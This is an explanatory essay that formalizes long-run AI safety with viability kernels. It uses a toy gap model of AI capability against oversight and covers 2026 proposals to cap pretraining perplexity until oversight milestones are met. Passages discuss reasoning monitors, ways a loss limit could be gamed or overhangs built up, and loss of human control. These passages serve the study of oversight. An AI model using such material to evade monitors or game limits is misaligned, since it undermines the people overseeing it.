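# Formalizing long-run AI safety as keeping the world inside a survivable set

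## What it means to keep a system inside a survivable set

Control theory is the study of how to steer systems that change over time, such as aircraft, chemical plants and robots. Much of it concerns performance, for example how fast an aircraft settles on a new course and how little fuel it burns on the way. A smaller part concerns survival, or keeping a system within limits it must never cross. The survivable set, technically called the viability kernel, contains every starting point from which the operators can do this forever with the actions available to them. In *Viability Theory*, Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011) compute such sets for landing aircraft, a small wheeled robot and the management of renewable resources.

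The same question can be asked, at least informally, about a society living with increasingly capable AI. Some conditions would be intolerable, and some means of steering exist, but nobody knows whether those means are enough to keep the society out of those conditions indefinitely. Whether the mathematics also applies depends on exactly what the definitions require, which is easier to see with a car than with a society.

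### A car approaching stopped traffic

A driver on a straight road sees a queue of stationary cars ahead. The distance d to the last car in the queue and the driver's speed v form the *state*, which is the list of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what can happen next. The state has to include speed because a car twenty metres from the queue can easily stop in time at walking pace but not at motorway speed. The *dynamics* is the rule by which the state changes. Here d shrinks at the rate v, and v rises or falls according to the pedals. The pedals are the *control*, an input that a decision-maker can choose within stated limits. Suppose the brakes can reduce the speed by at most 8 metres per second each second. The *acceptable set* contains the states the driver is willing to be in, which here means every state in which the car has not hit the queue.

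A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that brakes at its maximum of 8 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The driver can stop in time from 30 metres away, but from 20 metres away the car will hit the queue at about 9 metres per second even under full braking, although it has not hit anything yet.

Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) distinguishes "collision-free" from "safe". A robot is collision-free if its body does not currently touch an obstacle. It is safe if, in addition, some admissible control keeps it collision-free for all future time. Which states are safe depends on the brakes as well as the obstacles. With brakes of 10 instead of 8, the car at 20 metres could just barely stop in time.

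A controller cannot avoid failure merely by refusing, at each step, to enter a failed state. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that the instruction "do not fail at this step" may eventually become impossible to obey, because the system has already entered states from which every continuation fails.

### Invariance and the viability kernel

Write x for the state, K for the acceptable set and u for the control, which must lie in a permitted range U. The dynamics is then

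x′(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) in U,

where x′ is the rate of change of x.

Now fix a rule that assigns a control to each state, for example "brake fully whenever the car is moving". With the rule fixed, each starting state has a single future. A set S is *forward invariant* under that rule if the system never leaves S once inside:

if x(0) is in S, then x(t) is in S for all t ≥ 0.

Blanchini and Miani (2015), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, use the name positive invariance for the same thing. They also present the theorem that makes the property checkable, which the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942. Provided each starting state has only one future, a closed set is forward invariant exactly when, at every point of its boundary, the velocity of the system points into the set or runs along its edge. Nobody has to follow trajectories to the end of time. (Barrier functions are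 a descendant of this test.)

A set is *controlled invariant* if some rule for the controls makes it forward invariant. Forward invariance is thus a fact about a set and a particular rule, while controlled invariance is a fact about a set and everything the operators could do. The viability kernel of K puts the same idea in terms of starting states:

Viab(K) = { x₀ in K : there is a control u(·) such that x(t) stays in K for all t ≥ 0 }.

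The kernel is the largest controlled invariant set inside K. From any state in the kernel, some path stays in K for ever. Every later point on that path also has an endless acceptable future, which is the rest of the path, so the path never leaves the kernel. This makes the kernel controlled invariant. It is the largest such set because every state in a controlled invariant subset of K has an endless acceptable future and therefore belongs to the kernel.

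It also follows that a system that has left the kernel cannot return without first leaving K. If it could return while staying within K, that route would have been an acceptable future, and the system would never have been outside the kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) notes this for reinforcement learning, the training of software agents by trial and reward, where a trajectory that leaves the kernel can return only after visiting a failure state.

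A state belongs to the viability kernel if there is at least one admissible input that keeps the system in K. Aubin and his co-authors also define the invariance kernel, which contains the states from which *every* admissible input keeps the system in K. For the car, the viability kernel contains every state in which d is at least v²/16, but the invariance kernel is empty because the driver could accelerate into the queue from any distance.

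Which of the two matters depends on who picks the input. Aubin and colleagues point out that the equations may be identical in both cases. If the input is the pedals, worked by a driver trying to stay safe, it is enough that a safe control exists. If the input is the grip of the road surface, it is a *disturbance*, an input that nobody on the safety side chooses, and it is not enough that some lucky sequence of dry patches would keep the car safe. Blanchini and Miani similarly remark that one well-behaved solution is of little use to an engineer if it implies nothing about the others. Most real problems contain both kinds of input, so the useful claim is that some rule for the controls works for every disturbance in a stated range. The states for which this holds form the *guaranteed survivable set*.

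A society is inside its survivable set if some sequence of choices would let it survive. Disaster can still be nearly certain if the people in control are unlikely to make those choices.

### Where the ideas come from

Viability theory proper began with the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Viability Theory* traces it to a 1976 attempt to translate the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. "Chance" became x′ ∈ F(x), meaning that from each state the system may move with any velocity in a set F(x), so many futures are possible. "Necessity" became x ∈ K, meaning that the state must always stay within the constraint set K. The intended applications were living and social systems, from population genetics to markets, along with engineering.

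The picture is older than its formal version. *Viability Space Decomposition* (2026) traces it to the cybernetician Ross Ashby, who described an organism's physiological limits as a boundary around the states in which it counts as alive. Ecological modellers have since adopted the formal version too. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) uses viability kernels to sort the states of a managed system into qualitatively different regions by what sustainable management can still achieve from each.

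Control engineers developed much the same idea by a different route. Blanchini and Miani credit Witsenhausen, Glover and Schweppe, and Bertsekas and Rhodes with working out, around 1970, how to keep a system inside a prescribed "tube" of states despite bounded disturbances. They worked backwards from the final time. Engineers then largely dropped these methods because the computers of the time could not handle them, and returned to them as computing improved. *Set invariance in control* (Blanchini, 1999), a survey of the field in *Automatica*, lists 178 references.

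Aubin and colleagues, the founders of viability theory, distinguish systems that people designed, such as robots, from those that people only observe, such as economies. They consider the second kind harder to understand because nobody designed it. For social institutions, they hope for qualitative prescriptions, and only sometimes quantitative ones, as more data come in. A society with advanced AI contains many designed parts, but as a whole it surely belongs to the second kind.

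### How the goal differs from stability and from expected value

Engineers more often aim at stability, which roughly means that a system returns to a resting point, or at least stays near it, after a push. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system moves. Stability and invariance overlap because the region where such a function is below any given level is forward invariant. But Blanchini and Miani stress that invariance does not require a Lyapunov function, and that some invariant sets have no obvious connection to one.

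Neither stability nor viability implies the other. A car that has crashed into a lorry and come to rest is stable but not safe. One that circles a ring road forever, always leaving itself room to brake, stays safe without ever coming to rest. This seems to be an advantage of the viability framing for societies, since few people would define a good future as one that settles into an equilibrium. Aubin and colleagues made a related criticism of economics. They argued that an economy is never at equilibrium, so a theory of its survival should not have to assume that it is heading for one.

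Keeping a system inside an acceptable set differs even more from maximizing expected value. An expected-value maximizer multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose one policy yields 100 units of benefit for certain, while a second yields 200 with 99% probability and ruin otherwise. If ruin counts as a loss of 1,000, the second policy scores 198 − 10 = 188, so the maximizer chooses it. Someone whose goal is to stay in the acceptable set rejects it because of the 1% chance of ruin, however large the benefit.

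A large enough penalty can make the two agree. In this example, any loss above 9,800 makes the safe policy the better choice. Massiani and colleagues report an earlier general result in reinforcement learning that, with sufficiently large penalties for failure, policies that are optimal for the penalized problem are also optimal for the problem with a strict safety constraint. Their own paper adds a bonus for varying the choice of actions. With that bonus, no finite penalty reproduces the constrained solution exactly, but above a finite threshold the most likely action in each state is the right one. Their proofs cover deterministic systems with finitely many states and actions. If ruin can have any probability, however small, no finite penalty is large enough for every case. Cutting the risk in the example to one in a million raises the required loss to about 100 million.

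The strict constraint has its own weaknesses. It does not rank survivable futures, so a thriving society and a miserable one count alike unless the miserable one lies outside K. A decision-maker would normally go on to pick the best of the safe options. The constraint also gives no guidance when no available option rules out ruin. If the definition requires certainty, the survivable set is then empty, and a one-in-a-million risk of ruin counts the same as an even chance.

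### Why the idea appeals to people worried about irreversible catastrophe

A system that is acceptable today may not be able to stay acceptable. For most policy problems this hardly matters, because people notice that things have gone wrong and fix them. When the harm cannot be undone, the critical moment is when the last adequate response stops being available, and everything may still look fine then. Even careful monitoring of present conditions can miss that moment, and so can planning over too short a period. Derajić describes robot planners whose constraints apply only within a fixed look-ahead window. A planned path can satisfy every constraint and still end at high speed, close to an obstacle just beyond the window.

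The viability kernel also gives a precise form to claims of irreversible loss, which people often make loosely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) holds that anyone who makes such a claim must explain why the realistic routes to preservation or restoration would remain unavailable. In terms of the kernel, ruling out preservation means showing that the state leaves K under every available control.

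The kernel is defined by whether the system leaves K, not by whether it can return. The results of Massiani and colleagues, for instance, hold whether failure ends the run or allows the system to recover. There are therefore two points of no return, one where leaving K becomes unavoidable and one where recovery becomes impossible, and the mathematics locates only the first. Calling a set of social conditions "survivable" in this sense adds a separate claim, that the loss is permanent once the system leaves K. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanence separately by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that, given the catastrophe, the loss is permanent. The paper also warns that no benchmark or uncalibrated score shows that the world has crossed an existential threshold, and this warning applies to attempts to locate the boundary of K from existing measurements.

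### The gap model

A toy model makes it possible to work all this out exactly. Let g be how far AI capability exceeds society's capacity to oversee it, and let r be the yearly growth of g. Policy can speed up or slow down that growth, but only gradually:

g′ = r, r′ = u, with u between −0.5 and 0.5.

The acceptable set is g ≤ 10. The units and numbers are invented, and nobody has measured g. The model has the same structure as the car example, with 10 − g as the distance left, r as the speed and u = −0.5 as full braking.

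The survivable set depends on whether r is positive. If r is zero or negative, policy can hold u at 0 and the gap g will never rise, so every state with g ≤ 10 is in the survivable set.

If r is positive, the gap is growing, and the most cautious response is full braking. After t years of it, growth has fallen to r − 0.5t and the gap stands at

g + rt − 0.25t².

Growth reaches zero at t = 2r. Putting that into the formula gives the peak of the gap, g + 2r² − r² = g + r². From then on policy can hold u at 0 and the gap stays where it is. So full braking succeeds exactly when g + r² ≤ 10. No other choice does better, because any weaker control leaves r, and therefore g, at least as high at every moment. The survivable set is therefore

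g ≤ 10 when r ≤ 0, and g + r² ≤ 10 when r > 0.

| Yearly growth r | Highest survivable gap g | Years of full braking until growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |

The room needed to stop the gap from growing increases with the square of its growth rate, just as a car's braking distance increases with the square of its speed. At r = 2 and g = 6, policy can still keep the gap within the limit, but only just, since under full braking the gap climbs for four years and stops at 10. A state with g = 7 is acceptable now, three units below the limit, but even under full braking the gap crosses the limit after two years. At the current growth rate, the gap goes from 6 to 7 in six months. A planner who looked only one year ahead would see no problem at g = 7, since even with no braking the gap would then be 9.

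Nagumo's test permits only full braking on the curved part of the boundary, where r is positive. The quantity g + r² changes there at the rate r + 2ru = r(1 + 2u), which is zero under full braking and positive under anything weaker. Deep inside the set, any control is safe for a time. But no state is safe under every choice of u, because sustained acceleration takes the gap past 10 from any starting point.

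The doomed state at g = 7 also shows that the two points of no return can differ. If full braking continues, its gap peaks at 11 in the fourth year and falls back to 10 in the sixth. The equations don't determine whether those four years above the limit would be a temporary setback or a permanent catastrophe.

Aubin and colleagues list three kinds of remedy for cases where the available controls cannot keep a system within its constraints. The gap model, starting from g = 7 and r = 2, illustrates each. The first is to change the dynamics by adding new controls, and braking of two-thirds instead of one-half would be just enough. The second is to make the state jump, here by suddenly cutting the gap by one unit. The third is to change the constraints, and a limit of 11 would make the original state survivable. Changing the limit requires no change to the system itself, but it helps only if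 a gap of 11 really is tolerable.

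## Deciding which states are acceptable

All of the gap model's conclusions about survival depend on its invented limit of 10. For a real society, someone has to decide which harms count, choose measurable quantities to represent them, and set a numerical limit for each. Viability theory gives little help with these choices, because it takes the acceptable set K as given and works out the consequences.

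Making the acceptable set K smaller never adds states to its survivable set, because any path that stays inside the smaller set also stays inside the larger one. Drawing K too strictly is therefore safe, though it may exclude good futures or leave no survivable states at all. If K is too loose, it may include states that are already disastrous, and a proof that society stays inside it then doesn't rule out disaster. Nobody can observe "human control" directly, so any enforceable set will consist of limits on measured proxies. These limits protect people only if every state that satisfies them is acceptable.

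### Planetary boundaries

In 2009, Earth scientists proposed limits on nine processes that keep the planet stable, including climate change, freshwater use and ocean acidification. They called the region within these limits a safe operating space for humanity. This region is effectively an acceptable set. According to *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski and Rockström, 2025), each process has one or two "control variables". Control theorists would call these state variables, because they describe the condition of the planet and nobody sets them directly.

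The scientists based the limits on the Holocene, the stable period of the past 12,000 years, rather than on a theory of how civilizations collapse. According to *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* (2023), the Holocene is the only state of the planet that evidence shows can support the world as we know it. Beyond the Holocene range there may be a critical threshold past which the change becomes irreversible, but its position is uncertain. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* distinguishes that threshold from the boundary, which comes earlier and leaves a buffer. For carbon dioxide, the 2015 revision of the framework put the boundary at 350 parts per million and the zone of uncertainty between 350 and 450. The framework treats risk as increasing within that zone and high beyond it.

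A fixed-width buffer does not account for speed. Suppose researchers know only that the critical gap in the gap model lies between 8 and 12, and they cautiously put the boundary at 8. If policy starts full braking only when the gap reaches 8, the gap peaks at 8 + r².

| Yearly growth r on reaching 8 | Peak gap under full braking | Years spent above 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 5.7 |
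| 3 | 17 | 10.6 |

If the critical gap really is 10, the two-unit buffer is wide enough only when r is at most √2, or about 1.4. To keep the gap from exceeding the boundary of 8, policy has to start braking at a gap of 8 − r², which is 4 when r = 2.

Humanity had crossed three of the nine boundaries when scientists first published them. *Ecology, ethology, and evolution in the Anthropocene* gives the count as four by 2015 and six some years later. Ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025, and the *Planetary Health Check* (2026) from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) again finds seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) places four of them in the high-risk zone: climate change, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows, and novel entities such as synthetic chemicals. Part of the rise reflects new and revised limits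 rather than worsening conditions. But all seven are at their highest recorded levels, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken*. Only ozone depletion and aerosol pollution have improved over the past decade, and the global aerosol average can hide unsafe levels in some regions.

By this definition of K, the world starts outside the set, so the useful questions are whether humanity can get back inside, how long that would take, and what it would lose in the meantime. In the gap model, a society at g = 12 with no growth returns to 10 after 2.8 years of full braking. With r = 2, the gap first climbs to 16 and the return takes 8.9 years.

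The brakes in the gap model never wear out, but the planet's ability to recover might weaken. Boris Sakschewski, the 2026 assessment's lead author, warned that the Earth may be losing its buffering capacity, because heat, drought and fire can turn forests and soils from absorbers of carbon into sources of it. Time spent outside the set would then make it harder to return.

The scientists set the boundaries short of the critical thresholds, so crossing seven of them does not mean that seven catastrophes have occurred. If they had drawn K at the thresholds themselves, the world might still count as inside it, but there would be no warning of how close the edge was. Anyone who sets limits for AI faces the same trade-off between limits that give early warning and limits that mark the critical thresholds themselves.

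### Floors as well as ceilings

A world of mass poverty could stay within the planetary boundaries if it polluted little. The economist Kate Raworth therefore paired the boundaries with a "social foundation" of minimum standards for things like food, health and education. *Safe and just Earth system boundaries* similarly counts significant harm to people as well as the stability of the planet, which changes some of the limits. The limit on warming is 1.5 °C for safety alone but 1 °C once harm to people counts, and the world had already passed 1 °C when the paper was published.

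A floor and a ceiling can each be achievable alone but impossible to maintain together. Suppose the economy in the gap model comes to depend on AI outgrowing oversight by at least half a unit a year, so that K requires r ≥ 0.5 as well as g ≤ 10. Policy can satisfy either condition indefinitely but not both, because a gap that grows by at least 0.5 a year reaches 10 within twenty years, even from zero, and then exceeds it. The survivable set is therefore empty, which checking each limit separately would not reveal.

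OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes a goal with this structure. It calls for a balance of power in which no small set of actors can dominate the rest. It also says that no individual should be able to harm thousands of people easily, and that individuals should keep broad access to their tools. Together, these last two conditions set an upper and a lower limit on what one person can do with AI. Whether both limits can be met at once depends on how far defences keep up with attacks, and they could become incompatible as the technology changes.

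### Variables for AI

A limit meant to prevent extinction has to apply to something that changes before people start dying, such as whether an AI system can help design a pathogen, or how quickly a country can detect and contain one. The number of people alive is the most direct measure, and governments track it fairly well, but it falls too late to give warning. Developers can test for dangerous abilities before they release a model, so the results can come in time to act on. It is hard to decide what score is too high, because there are no past human extinctions to learn from.

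Reporting delays matter for every candidate. If a statistic appears a year late and growth holds steady at r units a year in the meantime, the true gap is r units above the latest figure. The highest reading from which policy can still succeed therefore falls from 10 − r² to 10 − r² − r, or from 6 to 4 when r = 2.

Loss of human control has better candidate variables, and some numbers already exist. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. This share can rise before any harm occurs, but it can also go from negligible to large in six months,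 faster than most governments can agree on a threshold.

If we choose the threshold for AI-led research the way Holocene conditions are chosen as safe for the planet, by staying close to what we have long experience of, it would be close to zero, since nearly all experience of keeping AI under control comes from years when people led the research. By that standard, Anthropic left the safe zone during 2026. A higher threshold might also be safe, but justifying it would require a theory of what goes wrong, because there is no long record of controlling AI at that level.

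The reading is also hard to check. Anthropic's estimate uses ratings from its own models, which is awkward when the question is how much to trust those models. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, checked a closely related quantity in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator enforcing a limit on this variable would need better access than the public has now.

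Gradual disempowerment is the hardest of the three to define precisely. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, create and take part. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may weaken with it. This can happen without any AI seizing power. They also expect losses in one domain to speed up losses in the others, since economic power shapes politics and culture, which is a reason not to set a separate limit for each domain.

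Labour's share of national income is a natural but imperfect variable for tracking people's influence. Statistical agencies already publish it, and it would probably fall well before people lost their influence for good. But it could also fall in a country whose citizens own the machines and firmly control the government, or stay high in one where people draw salaries for work that no longer matters. Voter turnout is worse, because people may go on voting after elections have stopped deciding much.

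A better candidate may be the time that a hospital, bank or ministry would need to go back to working without its AI systems. Drills could measure this time while going back is still possible, and a steady rise alone would be a warning. It covers only one part of disempowerment, though, because an organization that could do without AI may still never choose to.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

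In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about one variable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). His proposal concerns pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text.

The model gives a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. For each token that actually comes next, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average over a body of text is the *loss*, and *perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower loss, so an upper limit on capability is expressed as a lower limit on loss.

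Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear as the loss enters the range of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know which ones. He also expects that the main current methods of checking whether a model is aligned will work less well. He suggests that developers agree not to cross a first limit until the ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

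OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

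This is close to the gap model, where the permitted capability rises whenever oversight does. In the OpenAI proposal, permitted capability rises in steps, and each step requires reaching a monitoring milestone. But perplexity measures only the AI's capability. The milestones have to measure oversight, and so far nobody has defined one precisely enough to test.

The limit does have an advantage over the gap model's, because a lab approaching it can stop almost immediately. The lab can watch the loss during a training run and stop before crossing the limit, or not start the run. Any lab that wants to stay within the limit can easily do so, though its rivals may not want to. It is unclear how much safety a lab gains by staying within it.

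Capability can rise a lot while the loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, makes the same point over a longer period. OpenAI's own chart showed little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A loss limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between the two models.

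In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs toward more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because a limit that merely leaves something out can be supplemented later, whereas one that shifts effort toward what it doesn't cover may change what labs build in the meantime.

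*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example of gaming, in which a model never outputs the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its measured perplexity is infinite even though it may be extremely capable. Auditors would catch this, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed its training objective or data for reasons that might be legitimate.

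Even honest labs can produce misleading comparisons. Suppose two equally good models both have a total loss of 100 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.625. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit that didn't adjust for this would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment is not hard, which seems right. Davidmanheim also thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, so the same complaint would probably apply more strongly to a limit based on test scores.

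Under a cap on loss, researchers can go on finding better training methods that their labs do not use. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. It could leak to others, or take effect all at once if a lab abandoned the limit. In control terms, the measured state is incomplete, as a car's position is without its speed. A society at g = 8 could reach 11 within months if its labs held three units of unused progress, but not if they held none. Larsen and colleagues propose restricting the search for better algorithms as well.

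Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposed loss limit as a baseline that labs could improve on, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates. An overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. The main uncertainty is whether further progress in reinforcement learning needs better pretrained models. If it does, a floor under the loss slows reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that present pretrained models are already good enough to reach a superhuman AI researcher, and the long plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 gives that view some support. A loss limit therefore looks worth having as one constraint among several, but it does not define an acceptable set, because a society could satisfy it and still have lost control.

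### Who sets the thresholds

Science can help find where danger begins, but how much danger to accept is not a scientific question. The society in the earlier example knows only that its critical gap lies between 8 and 12. If every value in that range is equally likely, letting the gap reach 8 carries no risk of having passed the critical point, while the risk is 25% at 9 and 50% at 10. More research may narrow the range, but measurements can't determine which of these risks to take. The Earth scientists made such a choice when they put each boundary at the cautious end of its zone of uncertainty.

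More than 60 scientists wrote the 2026 planetary assessment, and its limits are not binding. The proposed AI limits, however, would bind the companies that are now suggesting what to measure, publishing the measurements and debating the first limit. OpenAI has said for years that others should set the limits. Its *Governance of superintelligence* says that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but that the company did not know how to design a mechanism for doing so. The November 2026 post also leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, without giving a procedure.

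Letting developers set their own limits is dangerous because the easiest way to stay within a limit is to move it. A lab about to cross a threshold can slow down, improve its monitoring, or argue that the threshold was too strict. Because the limits are already planned to loosen, the lab can easily present relaxing the threshold as progress. It would help to decide in advance what evidence justifies each change to a limit, and to have someone other than the lab judge that evidence.

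### The lock-in objection

A society could adopt a good limit on g and prove that it will never cross it, yet still be oppressive or stagnant. A world government that has frozen AI development and jails its critics can keep g ≤ 10 forever, and so can a world where nobody is oppressed but nothing improves. Critics can fairly say that the survivable-set approach would count both as successes.

A system can move freely within an invariant K, but it can get stuck if K contains a trap, a bad region that it never leaves under the rule that those in power follow. The safety goal may even make traps more likely, because an authority strong enough to enforce a limit on AI permanently can also enforce other things.

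The direct remedy is to exclude oppressive states from K by setting minimum levels for civil liberties alongside the upper limits on AI. This addresses the evils people already recognize but does less about those they don't. A committee defining the acceptable set in 1750 would probably have allowed slavery, and a guarantee of staying within that set would not have protected enslaved people.

A more ambitious reply is to restrict K to states from which people can still reach a range of different futures. That would exclude the permanent dictatorship without anyone having to list everything wrong with it. It would also exclude the stagnant world if the stagnation were inescapable.

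If using an option uses it up, a rule that the option must always stay open bans ever using it. In the gap model, for example, a society whose gap is not growing might be required always to have the option of letting the gap grow by three more units without passing 10. This means g must stay at or below 7. A society at 7 that uses the option ends up at 10, where it no longer has the option, so it has broken the rule. Applied to settling other planets or creating digital minds, such a rule could cause the stagnation it was meant to prevent. To avoid this, the requirement has to cover the range of options as a whole, or only those choices that people can later undo.

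A criterion based on preserving options also has to specify whose options count. A dictator may have more options than any democratic leader, so the total across society could rise while most people lose theirs. Preserving every option is also undesirable, since one of them is to hand control to AI permanently. Someone therefore has to choose which options to preserve, and this again raises the question of who decides.

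The most important option to protect is probably the ability to redraw K itself, because it lets later generations correct moral mistakes that the present one cannot see. By the nesting rule, loosening a limit never makes a survivable state unsurvivable, but tightening one can. A society at g = 5 and r = 2 is safe under a limit of 10, since its gap would peak at 9 under full braking. If its citizens then conclude that the limit should have been 8, even full braking cannot keep them within it. To keep that choice available, they would have had to stay in the smaller region where g + r² ≤ 8 all along, before they had decided to adopt the lower limit.

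## Modelling the dynamics and the available controls

Besides an acceptable set, a viability calculation needs a model of how the state changes and how people can influence it. The gap model describes this in two short equations, but nobody has shown that AI development follows them. Researchers have built more detailed models of AI and the economy, though most were meant for forecasting rather than for proving that a society can stay safe.

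### What the theorems require

A lake shows what a usable model of a social problem looks like. Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages*, study farms that let phosphorus run into a lake, where too much of it harms wildlife and drives away tourists. The state consists of the phosphorus inflow L and the concentration P in the water:

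L′ = u

P′ = −bP + L + aP^q/(m^q + P^q)

In the second equation, phosphorus enters the lake from the farms, leaves through sediment and outflow, and recycles within the lake at a rate that rises steeply once P nears m. The control u is the speed at which farmers and local authorities raise or lower the inflow, within agreed limits. The acceptable set requires L to be at least 0.1, so that the farms can operate, and P to be at most 1.4, so that the lake stays healthy. As in the gap model, some states in this set eventually lead out of it whatever controls are chosen.

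Like the car's speed, the inflow has to be part of the state, because two lakes with equal concentrations but different inflows will diverge. The modeller also needs a rule for how the state changes, including values for b, a, m and q, which researchers usually fit to past observations. The controls need limits too, because if there were no limit on how quickly policy in the gap model could slow growth, it could stop growth at once, and every acceptable state would be survivable.

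The theorems also require technical conditions on F(x), the set of velocities available at state x, and on the acceptable set K. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* lists three conditions on F: its graph is closed, each F(x) is convex, and every velocity v in F(x) satisfies ‖v‖ ≤ c(‖x‖ + 1) for some constant c. K must be closed. Under conditions of this kind, the viability kernel is also closed, and the system leaves K within a finite time from any state outside the kernel, whatever the controls.

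A closed set includes its own boundary. The proofs construct an endless safe path as the limit of paths that stay safe for one year, ten years, a hundred years and so on. That limit may touch the boundary of K, so the boundary has to count as acceptable. If the gap model required g < 10 instead of g ≤ 10, a society at r = 2 and g = 6 would fail, because its gap reaches exactly 10 even under full braking. Any society at r = 2 with a slightly smaller gap would survive, so survivable gaps would approach 6 without there being a highest one. Requiring K to be closed has no practical drawback.

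The growth condition prevents the state from becoming infinite in finite time. For example, if x′ = x² and x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 − t), which approaches infinity as t approaches one year. The solution can't be continued past that time, so it makes no sense to ask whether the system stays safe for ever.

Convexity means that if two velocities are available, so is every mixture of them. Suppose oversight advances at half the top speed of AI, and the law lets labs either run at top speed or stop. The gap between AI and oversight then always grows or shrinks at half the top speed. Labs can keep the gap near a chosen value by alternating daily between running and stopping, and nearer by alternating hourly, but they can't hold it constant. That would require running at half speed, which is the limit of these schedules but is forbidden by law. The proofs require such limits to be available.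 In practice, this rarely matters if the acceptable set has some width, because labs can stay inside it by alternating often enough.

### Default growth, brakes and delay

A model for policy must separate what would happen anyway from what policy can change. In the gap model the default is u = 0, and policy can shift it by up to 0.5. Only the sum of the default and the policy shift affects the gap, so underestimating the default acceleration is as harmful as overestimating how much policy can reduce it.

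The single control u also combines two kinds of policy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* writes the gap as the consequential capabilities of AI minus the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt it, so policy can act on either term. Halting a training run could take hours, whereas building a competent inspectorate takes years, so a realistic model would give each kind of policy its own limits and delays. The paper offers its formula only as a schematic and gives no rule for how either term changes.

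In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest several possible ways to slow AI progress. Governments could limit how far capabilities may rise in a given period, make further development conditional on safety measures, or prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres. These options still need to be developed, and their effects have not been measured. To include one in the equations, a modeller would have to know how much it slows progress and how soon.

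The second of these numbers can matter as much as the first. Suppose a society in the gap model orders full braking, but growth continues unchanged for a year before the order takes effect. The gap rises by r during that year and by a further r² under braking, so it peaks at g + r + r². At r = 2 the peak is g + 6, and the highest g from which braking can still succeed falls from 6 to 4. The year's delay in reporting described earlier lowers this threshold by the same amount, so a society with both delays has to order full braking when its latest reported gap is 2.

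Because of the delay, the state must also include orders that have not yet taken effect. Two societies with the same g and r have different futures if only one of them ordered the brakes eleven months ago.

### Models of growth and takeoff

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built the most detailed economic model of this kind. The state in its *GATE* (2025) includes labour, physical capital, computing hardware, the efficiency of hardware and software, and the size of the largest training run. Each has its own equation. Software efficiency S, for instance, grows at the rate

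S′/S = θS^(−φ)I^λ,

where I is spending on software research, λ measures how much extra spending helps, and a positive φ means that improvements get harder to find.

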